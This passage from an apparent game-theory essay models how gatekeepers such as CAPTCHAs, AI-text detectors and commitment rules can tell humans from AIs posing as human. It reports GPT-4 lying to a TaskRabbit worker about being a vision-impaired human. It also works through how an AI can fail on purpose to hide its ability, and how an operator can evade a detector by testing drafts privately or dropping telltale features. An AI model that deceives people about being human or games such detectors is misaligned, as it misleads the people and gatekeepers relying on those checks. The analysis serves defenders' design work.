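Gatekeepers who notice bots passing their test may want to make it more difficult. This works as long as the task is harder for AIs than for humans, because raising the difficulty can push the AI's cost back above v before humans give up. Once the task is easier for AIs, raising the difficulty makes humans give up first.

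Suppose the basic task costs an AI five cents and costs humans from 25 cents to $1, evenly spread, because some people are slower or busier than others. Difficulty multiplies all these costs, and access is still worth $2. The table shows who would be willing to do the task if it guaranteed entry.

| Difficulty | Cost to humans | Cost to an AI | Humans willing | AIs willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
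| 1 | $0.25 to $1 | $0.05 | all | all |
| 2 | $0.50 to $2 | $0.10 | all | all |
| 4 | $1 to $4 | $0.20 | one third | all |
| 8 | $2 to $8 | $0.40 | almost none | all |

The AIs would not drop out until difficulty passed 40. At difficulty 4, completing the task has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so it is evidence that the applicant is an AI. The first humans to drop out are those who find the task hardest, such as people with poor eyesight if the task is a visual puzzle.

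Gatekeepers may be prone to this mistake. In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), participants who earned money for accurately predicting an AI's success on tasks relied heavily on how hard the tasks seemed for humans. People who think this way overestimate how closely difficulty for humans matches difficulty for AI, and would expect a puzzle that is hard for a person to be hard for an AI too.

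### CAPTCHAs

The most familiar task of this kind is the CAPTCHA, the distorted text or grid of pictures that a website asks visitors to decipher. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford describe a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current programs cannot. "Public" means that anyone can know how the test works, so its security depends on an unsolved problem in AI rather than on a secret. They saw a benefit even if a CAPTCHA was broken, because whoever broke it would have solved a useful problem.

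In Spence's terms, a CAPTCHA was at first a signal that a human could send in a few seconds and a machine could not send at all. But in 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported that their neural network read the hardest category of distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own system, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs and compared them with published results for bots. On distorted text, people took roughly 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50 to 84 per cent of the time, while bots took under a second and were right almost every time. This task is now easier for bots than for people, so more distortion would mostly shut out people.

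Picture grids took longer to defeat. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved all the challenges they faced, compared with 68 to 71 per cent in earlier work. Designers have responded with new puzzles that need several steps of looking, reasoning and clicking. On Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark with 20 kinds of puzzle, humans succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time and the best AI agent 40 per cent. The benchmark tested models available in spring 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. Websites still use such checks in 2026, including X for flagged accounts.

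Even the 2025 gap between human and AI success rates gives a gatekeeper only limited evidence. Passing a puzzle once has a likelihood ratio of 0.933/0.4, or about 2.3, but a gatekeeper with p = 0.5 and d = 4 needs a ratio of 4. If applicants get three independent tries, almost every human passes, but so do 78 per cent of the AIs, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. With unlimited tries, the AI always passes eventually, and its success rate affects only the cost. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and works 40 per cent of the time, a pass costs a quarter of a cent on average.

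An AI that can't solve a puzzle may also get a person to do it. Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human* that during a safety evaluation in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker was also a kind of gatekeeper, relying on a claim that an AI could make as easily as a human.

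An AI can hire a human to solve the puzzle, so f is never higher than the solver's price, however hard the puzzle is for machines. If that price is $1 and access is worth $2, the separation condition fails. A harder puzzle raises the solver's price, but it also takes human applicants more time, and anyone whose time is worth more than the solver's will give up before the AI does.

*Dual Turing Test* (2025) also points out that CAPTCHAs rely on visual and audio puzzles and don't extend to open-ended dialogue. A moderator who reads applicants' reasons for joining needs some other task that favours people, and there may be fewer such tasks as AIs improve.

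### Failing by doing too well

An AI can give itself away by being too capable. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes a long tradition of arguing that an exceptionally capable machine would fail the Turing test, and cites a recent claim that GPT-4 fails because it is "too smart". Turing's early answer was to have the machine make deliberate mistakes, and modern systems can also hide their ability. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than not after the researchers told it to write tersely, mostly in lowercase and with little punctuation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*.

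To hide its ability well, though, an AI has to know how well people perform. Gans (2025) builds a theory of test design on this point in *Capability Inversion*. An AI can perform below its ability but not above it. If it overestimates humans in some domain, it will hold back too little and perform "suspiciously well". Gans calls a domain where this happens a capability inversion domain. His main result is that an AI that significantly overestimates human ability in even one domain cannot reliably pass an optimally designed test. He concludes that tests should concentrate on the human imperfections that AIs misunderstand rather than on what humans do well.

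The same reasoning applies to the access game. Suppose humans succeed at a given task with probability h, and the AI can succeed with probability at most k. By failing on purpose, the AI can lower its success rate to any value a between 0 and k.

- If k is below h, the AI falls short even when it tries its best. CAPTCHAs relied on this.
- If k is at least h and the AI knows h, it sets a = h. Success and failure then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the gatekeeper learns nothing.
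- If k is above h and the AI thinks that humans succeed more often than they do, it sets a above h. Each success then counts against it.

Suppose only 5 per cent of humans can repeat a very long number after a single glance (the numbers are again invented). The AI could do it every time, but it believes that 60 per cent of people can, so it deliberately fails 40 per cent of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.6, or 1/12, and a failure has one of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4.

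With p = 0.9, the gatekeeper needs a ratio of 0.44, so they refuse anyone who succeeds and admit anyone who fails. This turns away 5 per cent of the humans and 60 per cent of the AIs, and raises the gatekeeper's average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.7. With p = 0.5, the gatekeeper needs a ratio of 4. One failure isn't enough, but two independent failures on such tasks are, because their combined ratio is 5.6. Out of 100 humans and 100 AIs, about 90 humans and 16 AIs fail both, so the gatekeeper gains 90 from admitting the humans and loses 64 from admitting the AIs.

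This also explains why a single domain can be enough. An AI may imitate people perfectly in a thousand other areas, but the gatekeeper can ask only about the one it gets wrong. A test can be "optimally designed" in this way only if the gatekeeper already knows which area that is. A gatekeeper who has to guess will ask most of the questions in areas where the AI's answers look like anyone else's.

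The same arithmetic applies when an AI underestimates people. If humans pass a task 95 per cent of the time and the AI limits itself to 40 per cent, a human is 0.05/0.6 times as likely as the AI to fail, which is 1/12 again. In both cases the AI can be detected because it is wrong about how well people perform, and more raw ability wouldn't correct that.

The inversion catches an AI that is confidently wrong, but an AI that knows it is unsure has some protection. On the task that 5 per cent of humans pass, it could fail every time, and each failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence. Failing every time would be a bad policy on a task that nearly all humans pass, so the AI has to tell the two kinds of task apart, but it doesn't need an exact pass rate for either.

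Human applicants may change their behaviour too. The few who could pass the task will fail on purpose if they want to get in and know that success looks suspicious. This helps the gatekeeper, because no human is then rejected for doing unusually well. But if humans know which answer gets people in, the AIs probably have that information too.

### Whether AIs can learn how people fail

The inversion happens only if the AI is wrong about how often humans pass. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the AI would know that humans pass 5 per cent of the time and would pass exactly that often. A mistaken AI, like the credulous gatekeeper, would do better if it learned the true figures, which it or its operator could find out.

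Gans gives two reasons why the error might persist. It is hard to learn about failure from successful examples, and AIs don't have the experience of living in a body. Published writing, for example, usually contains the finished answer and leaves out the abandoned attempts. People know from living in a body roughly how much they can remember from a glance or how clumsy they get when tired, but they seldom have reason to write it down.

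Some kinds of human error are well documented, which could help an AI imitate them. Psychologists have measured them for more than a century, and AIs learn from the published results. Language models even seem to pick up some human errors in training. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), several language models took memory tests designed for people. One of these checks whether people falsely remember a word such as "sleep" after studying a list of related words that didn't include it. The models' pattern of errors was similar to the human one. The gatekeeper's arithmetic uses error rates, which can differ even when the patterns are similar, but a similar pattern gives an imitator a good start.

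Tests based on psychology have also become outdated quickly. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed a set of them in 2024 to keep bots out of online research. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that contemporary models could already solve those specific tests.

Some evidence also supports Gans. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models did not react as people did when researchers altered the meaning by changing a few words, and argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that models also reason inconsistently across tests and fail to form realistic habits. These findings suggest that a gatekeeper might use new situations and small changes of wording as tests. They are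 weaker evidence of how long the advantage would last, because they concern models asked to simulate people, not models that an operator had trained on human mistakes to get past a gatekeeper.

Such training might not need much data for any one task. Suppose the operator watches 20 people try the task with the 5 per cent pass rate and sees at most one success. If the true pass rate were 60 per cent, the chance of so few successes would be less than one in a million. An AI that saw this record would have little reason to keep its estimate of 60 per cent. It would therefore keep overestimating how often people pass only while the gatekeeper has records of human failure that the AI lacks.

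A capability inversion therefore depends on a secret that becomes harder to keep the more the test is used. A CAPTCHA can keep machines out even if its workings are public, as long as the underlying problem remains unsolved, but an inversion test works only if the human pass rate stays hidden. The gatekeeper must also measure that rate on real people first, and any of them can tell others about the test. Secrecy may be enough for a small server with an unusual question, but a large site that asks millions of visitors the same question would probably have to replace it often.

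### Tests that applicants know how to fake

A gatekeeper who can't keep the test secret has to design it assuming that applicants know how it works and will fake their results if they benefit. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test under those conditions. In their main example, a regulator wants to approve only cars that meet an emissions limit, but a manufacturer can fit a device that makes a car look cleaner during the test. Faking costs the manufacturer more the further the result is from the truth, and the regulator can't see whether it has happened.

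If faking is free, all cars get the same chance of approval under any test, and the regulator does no better than without one, as in the cheap-talk proof. If faking is costly, the regulator can use the cost, and the best test may encourage faking for some cars.

Suppose, for example, that cars are spread evenly from 3 units dirtier than the limit to 2 units cleaner, and that a manufacturer can only make a car look cleaner than it is. The regulator's benefit from approving a car equals the number of units by which the car is cleaner than the limit, and is negative if the car is dirtier. If faking one unit costs the manufacturer as much as approval is worth to it, the regulator should set the pass mark 1 unit stricter than the real limit. The manufacturer can then just afford to fake a pass for a car exactly on the limit, but not for a dirtier one. All the acceptable cars pass, some by faking,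 and all the dirty ones fail.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to induce it. Humans who deliberately fail a task at a gate to avoid looking too clever do something similar.

With cheaper faking, the regulator has to give something up. The table applies their formula to the same cars.

| Cost of faking one unit, as a share of approval's value | Pass mark | Chance for an acceptable car | Chance for a car 1 unit too dirty | Regulator's average payoff |
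|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 100% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.17 |
| 0 | none works | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If each unit of faking costs 1/4 of what approval is worth, the maker of a car that is 1 unit too dirty would have to spend three quarters of that value to fake the 3 units needed to reach the strictest possible mark. The regulator makes cheating no more profitable than honesty by approving such a car a quarter of the time if its maker doesn't fake. At 1/8, the maker of even the dirtiest car could afford to fake its way to certain approval, so the regulator also has to make approval less certain and turns away half of the acceptable cars.

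A gatekeeper can make the same two sacrifices. In the earlier example, the task costs an AI $1 and a human 50 cents, and access is worth $2. We assume that an AI doesn't fake being human when it would gain nothing by it.

With p = 0.5, the gatekeeper can use a test that fails half of all good performances at random. An AI would then have to pay $1 for an even chance of something worth $2, so it doesn't try. Of 100 humans and 100 AIs, 50 humans and no AIs get in. The gatekeeper gains 50, compared with nothing in the equilibrium without such a test, but deliberately turns away the other 50 humans.

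With p = 0.9, letting in some AIs is the better sacrifice. The test passes every good performance and a random half of the bad ones. An AI can pay $1 for certain entry or take an even chance of entry for free, and both options are worth $1 to it. Of 900 humans and 100 AIs, all the humans and 50 AIs get in. The gatekeeper gains 900 and loses 200, whereas admitting everybody would gain 900 and lose 400.

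The gatekeeper will be tempted to cheat in both cases. At p = 0.5, everyone who performed well was human, so there seems to be no reason to refuse half of them. At p = 0.9, everyone who performed badly was an AI. But if the gatekeeper acts on this, the AIs will start faking and the test will stop working. One remedy is for the test to report only "pass" or "fail". At p = 0.5, those who fail are then 50 humans and 100 AIs whom the gatekeeper can't tell apart, so refusing them all is the right decision. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, in their model, a designer who can commit to such a test gains nothing by also being able to commit to the final decisions.

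Faking also harms applicants who deserve to get in. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's numerical example, the manufacturer may lose more than half of what it would have earned under full information, even though the regulator makes no errors. People who fill in ever longer forms to prove they are human are in a similar position.

### When the gatekeeper can see how much faking goes on

Detecting fakery helps the gatekeeper most when faking is easy. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a gatekeeper who learns how often the other side fakes before deciding. If the other side can be only one of two types, the best test then gives the gatekeeper at least half of what they would get if they could see the type, even if faking takes no effort. It does this by using more than two grades, so that faking lowers the value of a grade that would otherwise be good enough.

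A simplified version for the gate has three grades, "human", "unclear" and "AI". Suppose 160 humans and 160 AIs apply, one operator runs all the AIs, and the threshold stays at 0.8. The test grades half of the humans "human" and the other half "unclear". If none of the AIs fake anything, it grades 20 of them "unclear" and 140 "AI". The "unclear" group then contains 80 humans and 20 AIs, which just meets the threshold for admission, so the operator gets 20 AIs in without faking.

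Suppose the operator makes 40 of the AIs imitate humans perfectly. Twenty of them are graded "human" and 20 "unclear", along with 15 of the AIs that didn't fake. The "unclear" group now has 80 humans and 35 AIs, so its share of humans is below the threshold and the gatekeeper refuses the whole group. The only AIs that get in are the 20 graded "human". The operator is no better off than without faking, and faking more than 40 would make the gatekeeper refuse the "human" group too. Without faking, the gatekeeper gains 160 from the humans and loses 80 to the AIs, for a total of 80, half of what they would earn if types were visible.

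The manufacturer in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model has another reason to limit its faking. It chooses how much to fake before it knows whether a car is clean, so it also loses when a clean car is denied approval because faking has devalued its grade. An operator who runs only AIs doesn't care what happens to the humans, so the gate needs a larger "unclear" group than in their model. If the 160 AIs belonged to 160 operators, even that larger group would not be enough, for the same reason that a posing rule is harder to keep with many operators.

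## Adding a detector that makes mistakes

An AI that claims to be human may reveal itself through its phrasing, its timing or the way it moves a mouse. A gatekeeper can run a detector that flags these signs, but it will miss some AIs and mistakenly flag some humans.

In the game behind *RogueAI* (2026), players face two AI agents and must identify the deceptive one. The researchers trained a simple classifier on four surface features of the agents' text: length, hedging, question marks and ellipses. It picked the deceptive agent 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent for the human players. The strongest clue was the number of question marks, because the deceptive agent tended to deflect questions by asking its own. Even a rule of always accusing the agent that wrote fewer words was right 60.8 per cent of the time. A gatekeeper who sees one applicant at a time has a harder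 job because there is no second agent for comparison.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 70 per cent of the AIs that pose as human and for 10 per cent of humans (these rates are invented). As before, b = 1 and d = 4, and full access is now worth v = 1 to every applicant. Every applicant claims to be human. The likelihood ratio of human to AI is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 if the detector stays silent and 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 if it raises an alarm.

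If p = 0.6, then 600 of every 1,000 applicants are human and 400 are AIs. The detector does not flag 540 of the humans and 120 of the AIs. An unflagged applicant is therefore human with probability 540/660, or about 0.82, and the gatekeeper admits the unflagged applicants. The gatekeeper gains 540 from the humans and loses 480 from the AIs, for a net gain of 60, or 0.06 per applicant.

With p = 0.5, the same detector stays silent for 450 of 500 humans and 150 of 500 AIs. The posterior probability that an applicant is human after silence is 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8, so the gatekeeper refuses everybody. The detector is as accurate as before, but it no longer affects any decision.

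If the detector stays silent, the gatekeeper admits the visitor when p is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If the detector raises an alarm, the gatekeeper refuses the visitor when p is below 28/29, or about 0.97. When p is below 4/7 or above 28/29, the gatekeeper can ignore the detector because the prior alone determines the decision.

### Signalling games with evidence

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector of this kind to a cheap-talk game. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages, and a message is true if it matches the sender's type. The detector raises an alarm at one rate for false messages and at a lower rate for true ones. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the type. If the two rates were equal, this would be ordinary cheap talk. If they were 1 and 0,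 the receiver could verify every message.

The main example is a computer network with some honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user needs. The attacker wants to target the real machines and avoid the honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots idle, but the defender can run programs that make either kind look like the other. The attacker may notice the disguise, for instance because all the traffic comes from one automated source.

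The equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots. With the payoffs that Pawlick and colleagues use, and alarm rates of 0.9 for disguised machines and 0.3 for undisguised ones, their formulas give five ranges:

| Share of honeypots | What the defender does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| under 9% | makes every machine look busy, or every machine look idle | attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | makes every machine look busy | attacks everything |
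| 19% to 67% | disguises some machines of each kind | relies on appearances unless there is an alarm |
| 67% to 83% | makes every machine look idle | leaves everything alone |
| over 83% | makes every machine look busy, or every machine look idle | leaves everything alone |

In the middle range no pooling equilibrium exists. Suppose that every machine looked busy and the attacker attacked only when there was no alarm. A disguised honeypot would then be attacked 10 per cent of the time. If the defender left it idle, it would set off a false alarm 30 per cent of the time, and an attacker who took the alarm to mean a real machine in disguise would attack it. The defender would therefore do better to drop the disguise. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the pooling equilibrium also fails under the other ways an attacker might respond to an idle machine.

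The defender therefore has to randomise. When 28 per cent of the machines are honeypots, the defender disguises about 53 per cent of the honeypots and 9 per cent of the real machines. After an alarm, the attacker disbelieves the machine's appearance 83 per cent of the time.

Both types of sender in the honeypot game want the receiver to guess wrong, but a human in the access game wants the gatekeeper to guess right. Humans therefore have no reason to stop claiming to be human, so pooling survives at p = 0.6 even though the gatekeeper relies on the detector.

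Pawlick and colleagues also find that a deceptive sender sometimes benefits from a better detector. If 10 per cent of the machines are honeypots and the detector is poor, the attacker ignores it and attacks everything, which harms the defender badly. With a good detector, the attacker is selective, and some real machines escape attack. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, had already found this in an earlier version of the model. In that version, the attacker attacks everything once real machines exceed about 60 per cent of the network. Between roughly 60 and 70 per cent, the defender does better if the attacker has even a weak detector, with alarm rates of 0.8 and 0.5.

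AIs at the gate can benefit in the same way. With p = 0.6 and no detector, the gatekeeper refuses everybody, because the prior is below 0.8. With the detector, 30 per cent of the AIs get in. They need the detector to catch most of the others, because otherwise the gatekeeper would still refuse everybody. At p = 0.5, the gatekeeper would admit 25 of 100 AIs if the detector caught exactly three quarters of them and never accused a human. The quarter rule let in the same number but required a promise from an operator.

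### Misses or false alarms

Pawlick and colleagues measure a detector's quality by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its catch rate. The detector at the gate scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the attacker's detector in the honeypot example scores the same, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. They call a detector like the gate's conservative, because it misses liars at a higher rate than it falsely accuses honest senders, and one like the attacker's aggressive, because its false-alarm rate is the higher of the two.

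When the receiver loses equally from either mistake, aggressive detectors make senders tell the truth at least half the time and conservative ones at most half the time. For the middle range, the formulas give 75 per cent honest messages when the detection and false-alarm rates are 0.9 and 0.3, but only 25 per cent when they are 0.7 and 0.1. But the reason applies only to senders who want the receiver to guess wrong. An aggressive detector's many false alarms make the receiver disbelieve honest messages, which helps such a sender but never an applicant at the gate.

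They also offer two propositions, based on numerical experiments and not yet proved: the receiver's payoff never falls as the detector's quality improves, and for a given quality it is highest when the detector makes both kinds of error at the same rate. The second doesn't carry over to the access game. The table compares three detectors of quality 0.6 when every AI poses as human.

| Prior p | No detector | Catches 70%, false alarms 10% | Catches 80%, false alarms 20% | Catches 90%, false alarms 30% |
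|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The balanced detector is never the only best choice. A gatekeeper who follows the detector earns

p(1 − false-alarm rate)b − (1 − p)(1 − catch rate)d.

Raising both rates by one percentage point keeps quality the same. The gatekeeper loses pb/100 by turning away more humans and gains (1 − p)d/100 by excluding more AIs. The gain is larger than the loss whenever p is below d/(b + d), the admission threshold. A gatekeeper should therefore accept more false alarms when facing many AIs and more misses when facing few. Real detectors don't allow an exact one-for-one exchange, but the direction is the same. After a surge of bots, a server that leaves its detector's settings unchanged will probably be too lenient.

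### When the type is a matter of degree

Some accounts are only partly automated. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, study a sender whose type t can be any number between 0 and 1. In an access game, t could be the share of an account's posts that a person writes.

The sender reports a number r, and the receiver responds with an estimate of t. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender wants the estimate to exceed t by a fixed amount g, but a false report now lowers the sender's payoff by k(r − t)². A mostly automated account takes more work to pass off as human than a slightly automated one.

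At the lower end of the scale every sender exaggerates, and the receiver isn't fooled. A small increase in the report raises the estimate, which benefits the sender in proportion to g, but it also adds to the cost of exaggerating in proportion to k(r − t). The sender stops where the two balance, which gives

dr/dt = g / [k(r − t)].

Higher types send higher reports, so the receiver can work out the true type from any report. Zhang and Zhu call a range where this holds undeceivable. In Sobel's terms, senders in this range lie without deceiving the receiver.

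The exaggeration eventually runs into the top of the scale, since no account can claim to be more than fully human. If all types are equally likely, this happens at

t = 1 − (g/k)(1 − e^(−k/g)).

Above this point, all senders report 1, so the report no longer identifies the type. Zhang and Zhu call a range deceivable if the receiver knows only that the type lies somewhere in it and must choose one response for the whole range. The receiver's beliefs may still be correct on average, so Fallis and Lewis would probably describe this as keeping the receiver in the dark.

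With g = 1/8 and k = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.31. The gatekeeper could then identify exactly how automated an account was if a person wrote less than 31 per cent of its posts, but could not tell a half-automated account from a human one. If lying cost more, so that k/g rose from 0.8 to 10, the cut-off would be 0.90. The cut-off never reaches 1, so there is always a range in which the gatekeeper can be deceived.

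A receiver can investigate inside that range. In Zhang and Zhu's example, the penalty for lying is so small (k = 1/64) that no type separates from the others. Senders still use the wording of otherwise identical reports to reveal whether their type is above or below 1/4. The receiver then uses a test that is right 90 per cent of the time to investigate which half of that range the type is in. This cuts the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.02.

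### Giving AIs a reason to declare themselves

In the gate example with two types and p = 0.5, a detector that catches 70 per cent of AIs is too weak to persuade the gatekeeper to open the gate. Suppose the gatekeeper now offers limited access, such as a labelled account, to any AI that declares it is an AI. Limited access is worth 0.15 to the AI, compared with 1 for full access, and for simplicity it neither helps nor harms the gatekeeper. An AI that poses as human and fails gets nothing, because if it could still get limited access, it would always try posing first.

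If every AI posed as human, the gatekeeper would refuse everybody, and an AI would do better to say it is an AI. If none did, the gatekeeper would admit everyone who claimed to be human, even after an alarm, and an AI would do better to pose. So in equilibrium both sides must randomise. Let r be the probability that an AI poses, and let x be the share of applicants claiming to be human and raising no alarm whom the gatekeeper admits.

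- The gatekeeper randomises only if the posterior after silence is exactly 0.8. At p = 0.5 this requires a likelihood ratio of 4, so 0.9/(0.3r) = 4 and r = 0.75.
- An AI randomises only if posing and declaring are worth the same. A posing AI escapes the alarm with probability 0.3 and then gets in with probability x, so 0.3x = 0.15 and x = 0.5.

With 400 humans and 400 AIs, 300 of the AIs pose as human. The detector flags 40 humans and 210 of these AIs, and the gatekeeper refuses them all. The detector stays silent for the other 360 humans and 90 posing AIs, and the gatekeeper admits half of each group. The 180 admitted humans bring a gain of 180 and the 45 admitted AIs a loss of 180, so the gatekeeper's expected payoff is 0.

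The offer helps the humans, since 45 per cent of them now get in and none did before. It doesn't help the gatekeeper, and a slightly better offer wouldn't either. If limited access were worth 0.2, the gatekeeper would have to admit two thirds of the silent group to keep AIs indifferent, but 75 per cent of AIs would still pose as human and the gatekeeper's payoff would still be 0.

This changes once limited access is worth more than 0.3, because an AI would then rather declare itself than rely on the detector missing it. It has a reason to pose as human only if the gatekeeper might admit it despite an alarm. In the resulting equilibrium, one AI in 28 poses, the gatekeeper admits everyone who raises no alarm, and the payoff jumps to about 0.43. How much it is worth spending on a better offer therefore depends on whether the offer can exceed 0.3.

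### Committing to refuse humans

The gatekeeper can also gain from the offer of 0.15 by announcing a binding rule. Suppose the rule is to admit 49 per cent of those who raise no alarm and nobody who raises one. Posing is then worth 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147 to an AI, slightly less than the 0.15 from limited access, so every AI declares itself. The gatekeeper admits 44.1 per cent of the humans and no posing AIs, for a payoff of 0.5 × 0.441, or about 0.22. As the rate rises from 49 towards 50 per cent, the payoff approaches 0.225.

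The admission rate is almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium. But without commitment, the gatekeeper turns away half of the silent group only because enough of them are AIs to make admission unprofitable. A gatekeeper bound by a rule doesn't need that reason, so all the AIs can be honest. The AIs still get 0.15 each, and the humans' chance of entry falls by less than one percentage point.

Whether commitment is worthwhile depends on the prior:

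| Prior p | Payoff without commitment | Payoff from committing to admit just under half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.315 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Above about 0.73, refusing so many humans costs more than letting some AIs in, and the gatekeeper should admit everybody who raises no alarm.

A Stackelberg leader is a player who moves first and whose choice the other player then observes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, explain that security models often give this role to the defender, on the cautious assumption that attackers will see the defence and adapt to it. The idea also has a long history in the study of inspections, where an inspector checks whether somebody is keeping to an agreement. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who becomes the leader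 by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines deterrence as making the expected gain from a violation smaller than the gain from behaving legally, and the 49 per cent rule does this at the gate. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that even when false alarms are possible, the other side still complies, under reasonable assumptions, when the inspector has announced the procedure in advance.

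The rule is hard to keep to once it works. If every AI declares itself, every alarm is false, so the gatekeeper is tempted to admit everyone who claims to be human. The same problem arose with the test that failed good performances at random. Perez-Richet and Skreta's remedy, reporting only "pass" or "fail", doesn't work here, because the AIs have already identified themselves, so the gatekeeper knows that everyone who fails is human.

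A volunteer moderator who reads each application would find this rule hard to follow. The rule is more credible if software makes the decision, the moderators can't override it, and outsiders can check that the random draw is fair. A stable reputation could also make it credible. Suppose a gatekeeper with p = 0.5 handles a new group of applicants each week. Admitting every claimant for one week raises that week's payoff from nearly 0.225 to 0.5. If AIs notice and the game returns to the mixed equilibrium, the gatekeeper loses 0.225 in each later week, so its losses exceed the gain within two weeks. This assumes that AI operators can observe the admission rate and that the gatekeeper cares about later weeks. A server that rarely admits people, or is about to close registrations, would lose less by breaking the rule.

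The rule also can't deter AIs that have no use for limited access. A spam bot that can't post spam from a labelled account gains nothing by declaring itself, so it will pretend to be human whenever it has any chance of getting in.

### When the AI learns how the detector works

Pawlick and Zhu assume that both sides know the detector's error rates. Zhang and Zhu instead treat the accuracy of the investigation as the receiver's private information. Whether a gatekeeper does better with public or private error rates depends on what AIs would believe about the rates if they didn't know them.

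Suppose the gatekeeper follows the 49 per cent rule but AIs think the detector catches only 60 per cent of them. They then expect posing to be worth 0.4 × 0.49, or about 0.2, so they all pose, and the gatekeeper loses about 0.07 per applicant. Publishing the true catch rate, with evidence, would prevent this. But if AIs believe the detector catches 90 per cent, the gatekeeper should not publish the true rate. AIs then expect posing to be worth at most 0.1, even if everyone who raises no alarm is admitted, so the gatekeeper can commit to that rule and earn 0.45.

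An AI that knows the catch rate can work out whether posing is worthwhile. An operator with a copy of the detector can also learn how to avoid an alarm, by writing several applications, testing each one in private, and submitting one that raises no alarm. If each draft independently has a 70 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, the probability that at least one of three raises no alarm is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so the detector now misses about 66 per cent of posing AIs, up from 30 per cent. If the gatekeeper doesn't realise this and keeps to the 49 per cent rule, all the AIs pose and the loss is about 0.42 per applicant. A gatekeeper who does realise it can restore honesty only by admitting fewer than 23 per cent of the applicants who raise no alarm, which reduces the payoff to about 0.10.

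Such evasion can also backfire on the AIs. With p = 0.6 and no limited access on offer, 30 per cent of them got past the original detector. If they all use three drafts, silence from the detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.66, or about 1.4. The gatekeeper needs 2.7 to admit anyone, so a gatekeeper who knows about the drafts refuses everybody. Separate operators are likely to test their drafts anyway, for the same reason that they wouldn't keep to a posing rule.

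Zhang and colleagues describe the alarm as a second move by chance, whose probability neither side can control. This is reasonable for a trace that an AI can't suppress, but an AI can suppress many clues. The classifier in *RogueAI* relied most on question marks, and an agent that knew this could stop answering questions with questions. The researchers fitted the classifier to finished sessions, so its 75.6 per cent accuracy doesn't show how well it would do against agents that had adapted to it. Against such agents, any detector could rely only on the differences from human behaviour that they couldn't remove.

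The gatekeeper may not know the current error rates either, since measuring them normally requires a set of applicants whose types are already known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes a way to avoid labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards successful lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The proposal includes a warning that a detector might learn some peculiarity of the game and should also be tried on related games. A win rate also doesn't give the gatekeeper the separate miss and false-alarm rates that the calculations above require.

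A gatekeeper who is unsure of these rates can leave a margin for error. At p = 0.5, committing to admit 40 per cent of the silent group earns the gatekeeper 0.18 instead of nearly 0.225, but AIs stay honest as long as the detector misses fewer than 37.5 per cent of them. If the detector stopped working, the gatekeeper could switch it off and commit to admitting just under 15 per cent of claimants at random. AIs would still do best by declaring, and the gatekeeper would earn nearly 0.075.

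## How closely an AI must imitate human answers

The detector in the earlier examples caught 70 per cent of the AIs and mistook 10 per cent of the humans for AIs. How often humans and AIs give each possible answer determines whether any detector can do that well, and how closely an AI must imitate human answers.

### When an AI is certain to get in

The gatekeeper admits an applicant whose answer has a likelihood ratio of at least

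K = (d/b) × (1 − p)/p.

An AI is therefore certain to get in if none of the answers it might give has a ratio below K. Let h(x) be the probability that a human gives the answer x, and a(x) the probability that an AI does. The condition is then

a(x) ≤ h(x)/K for every answer x.

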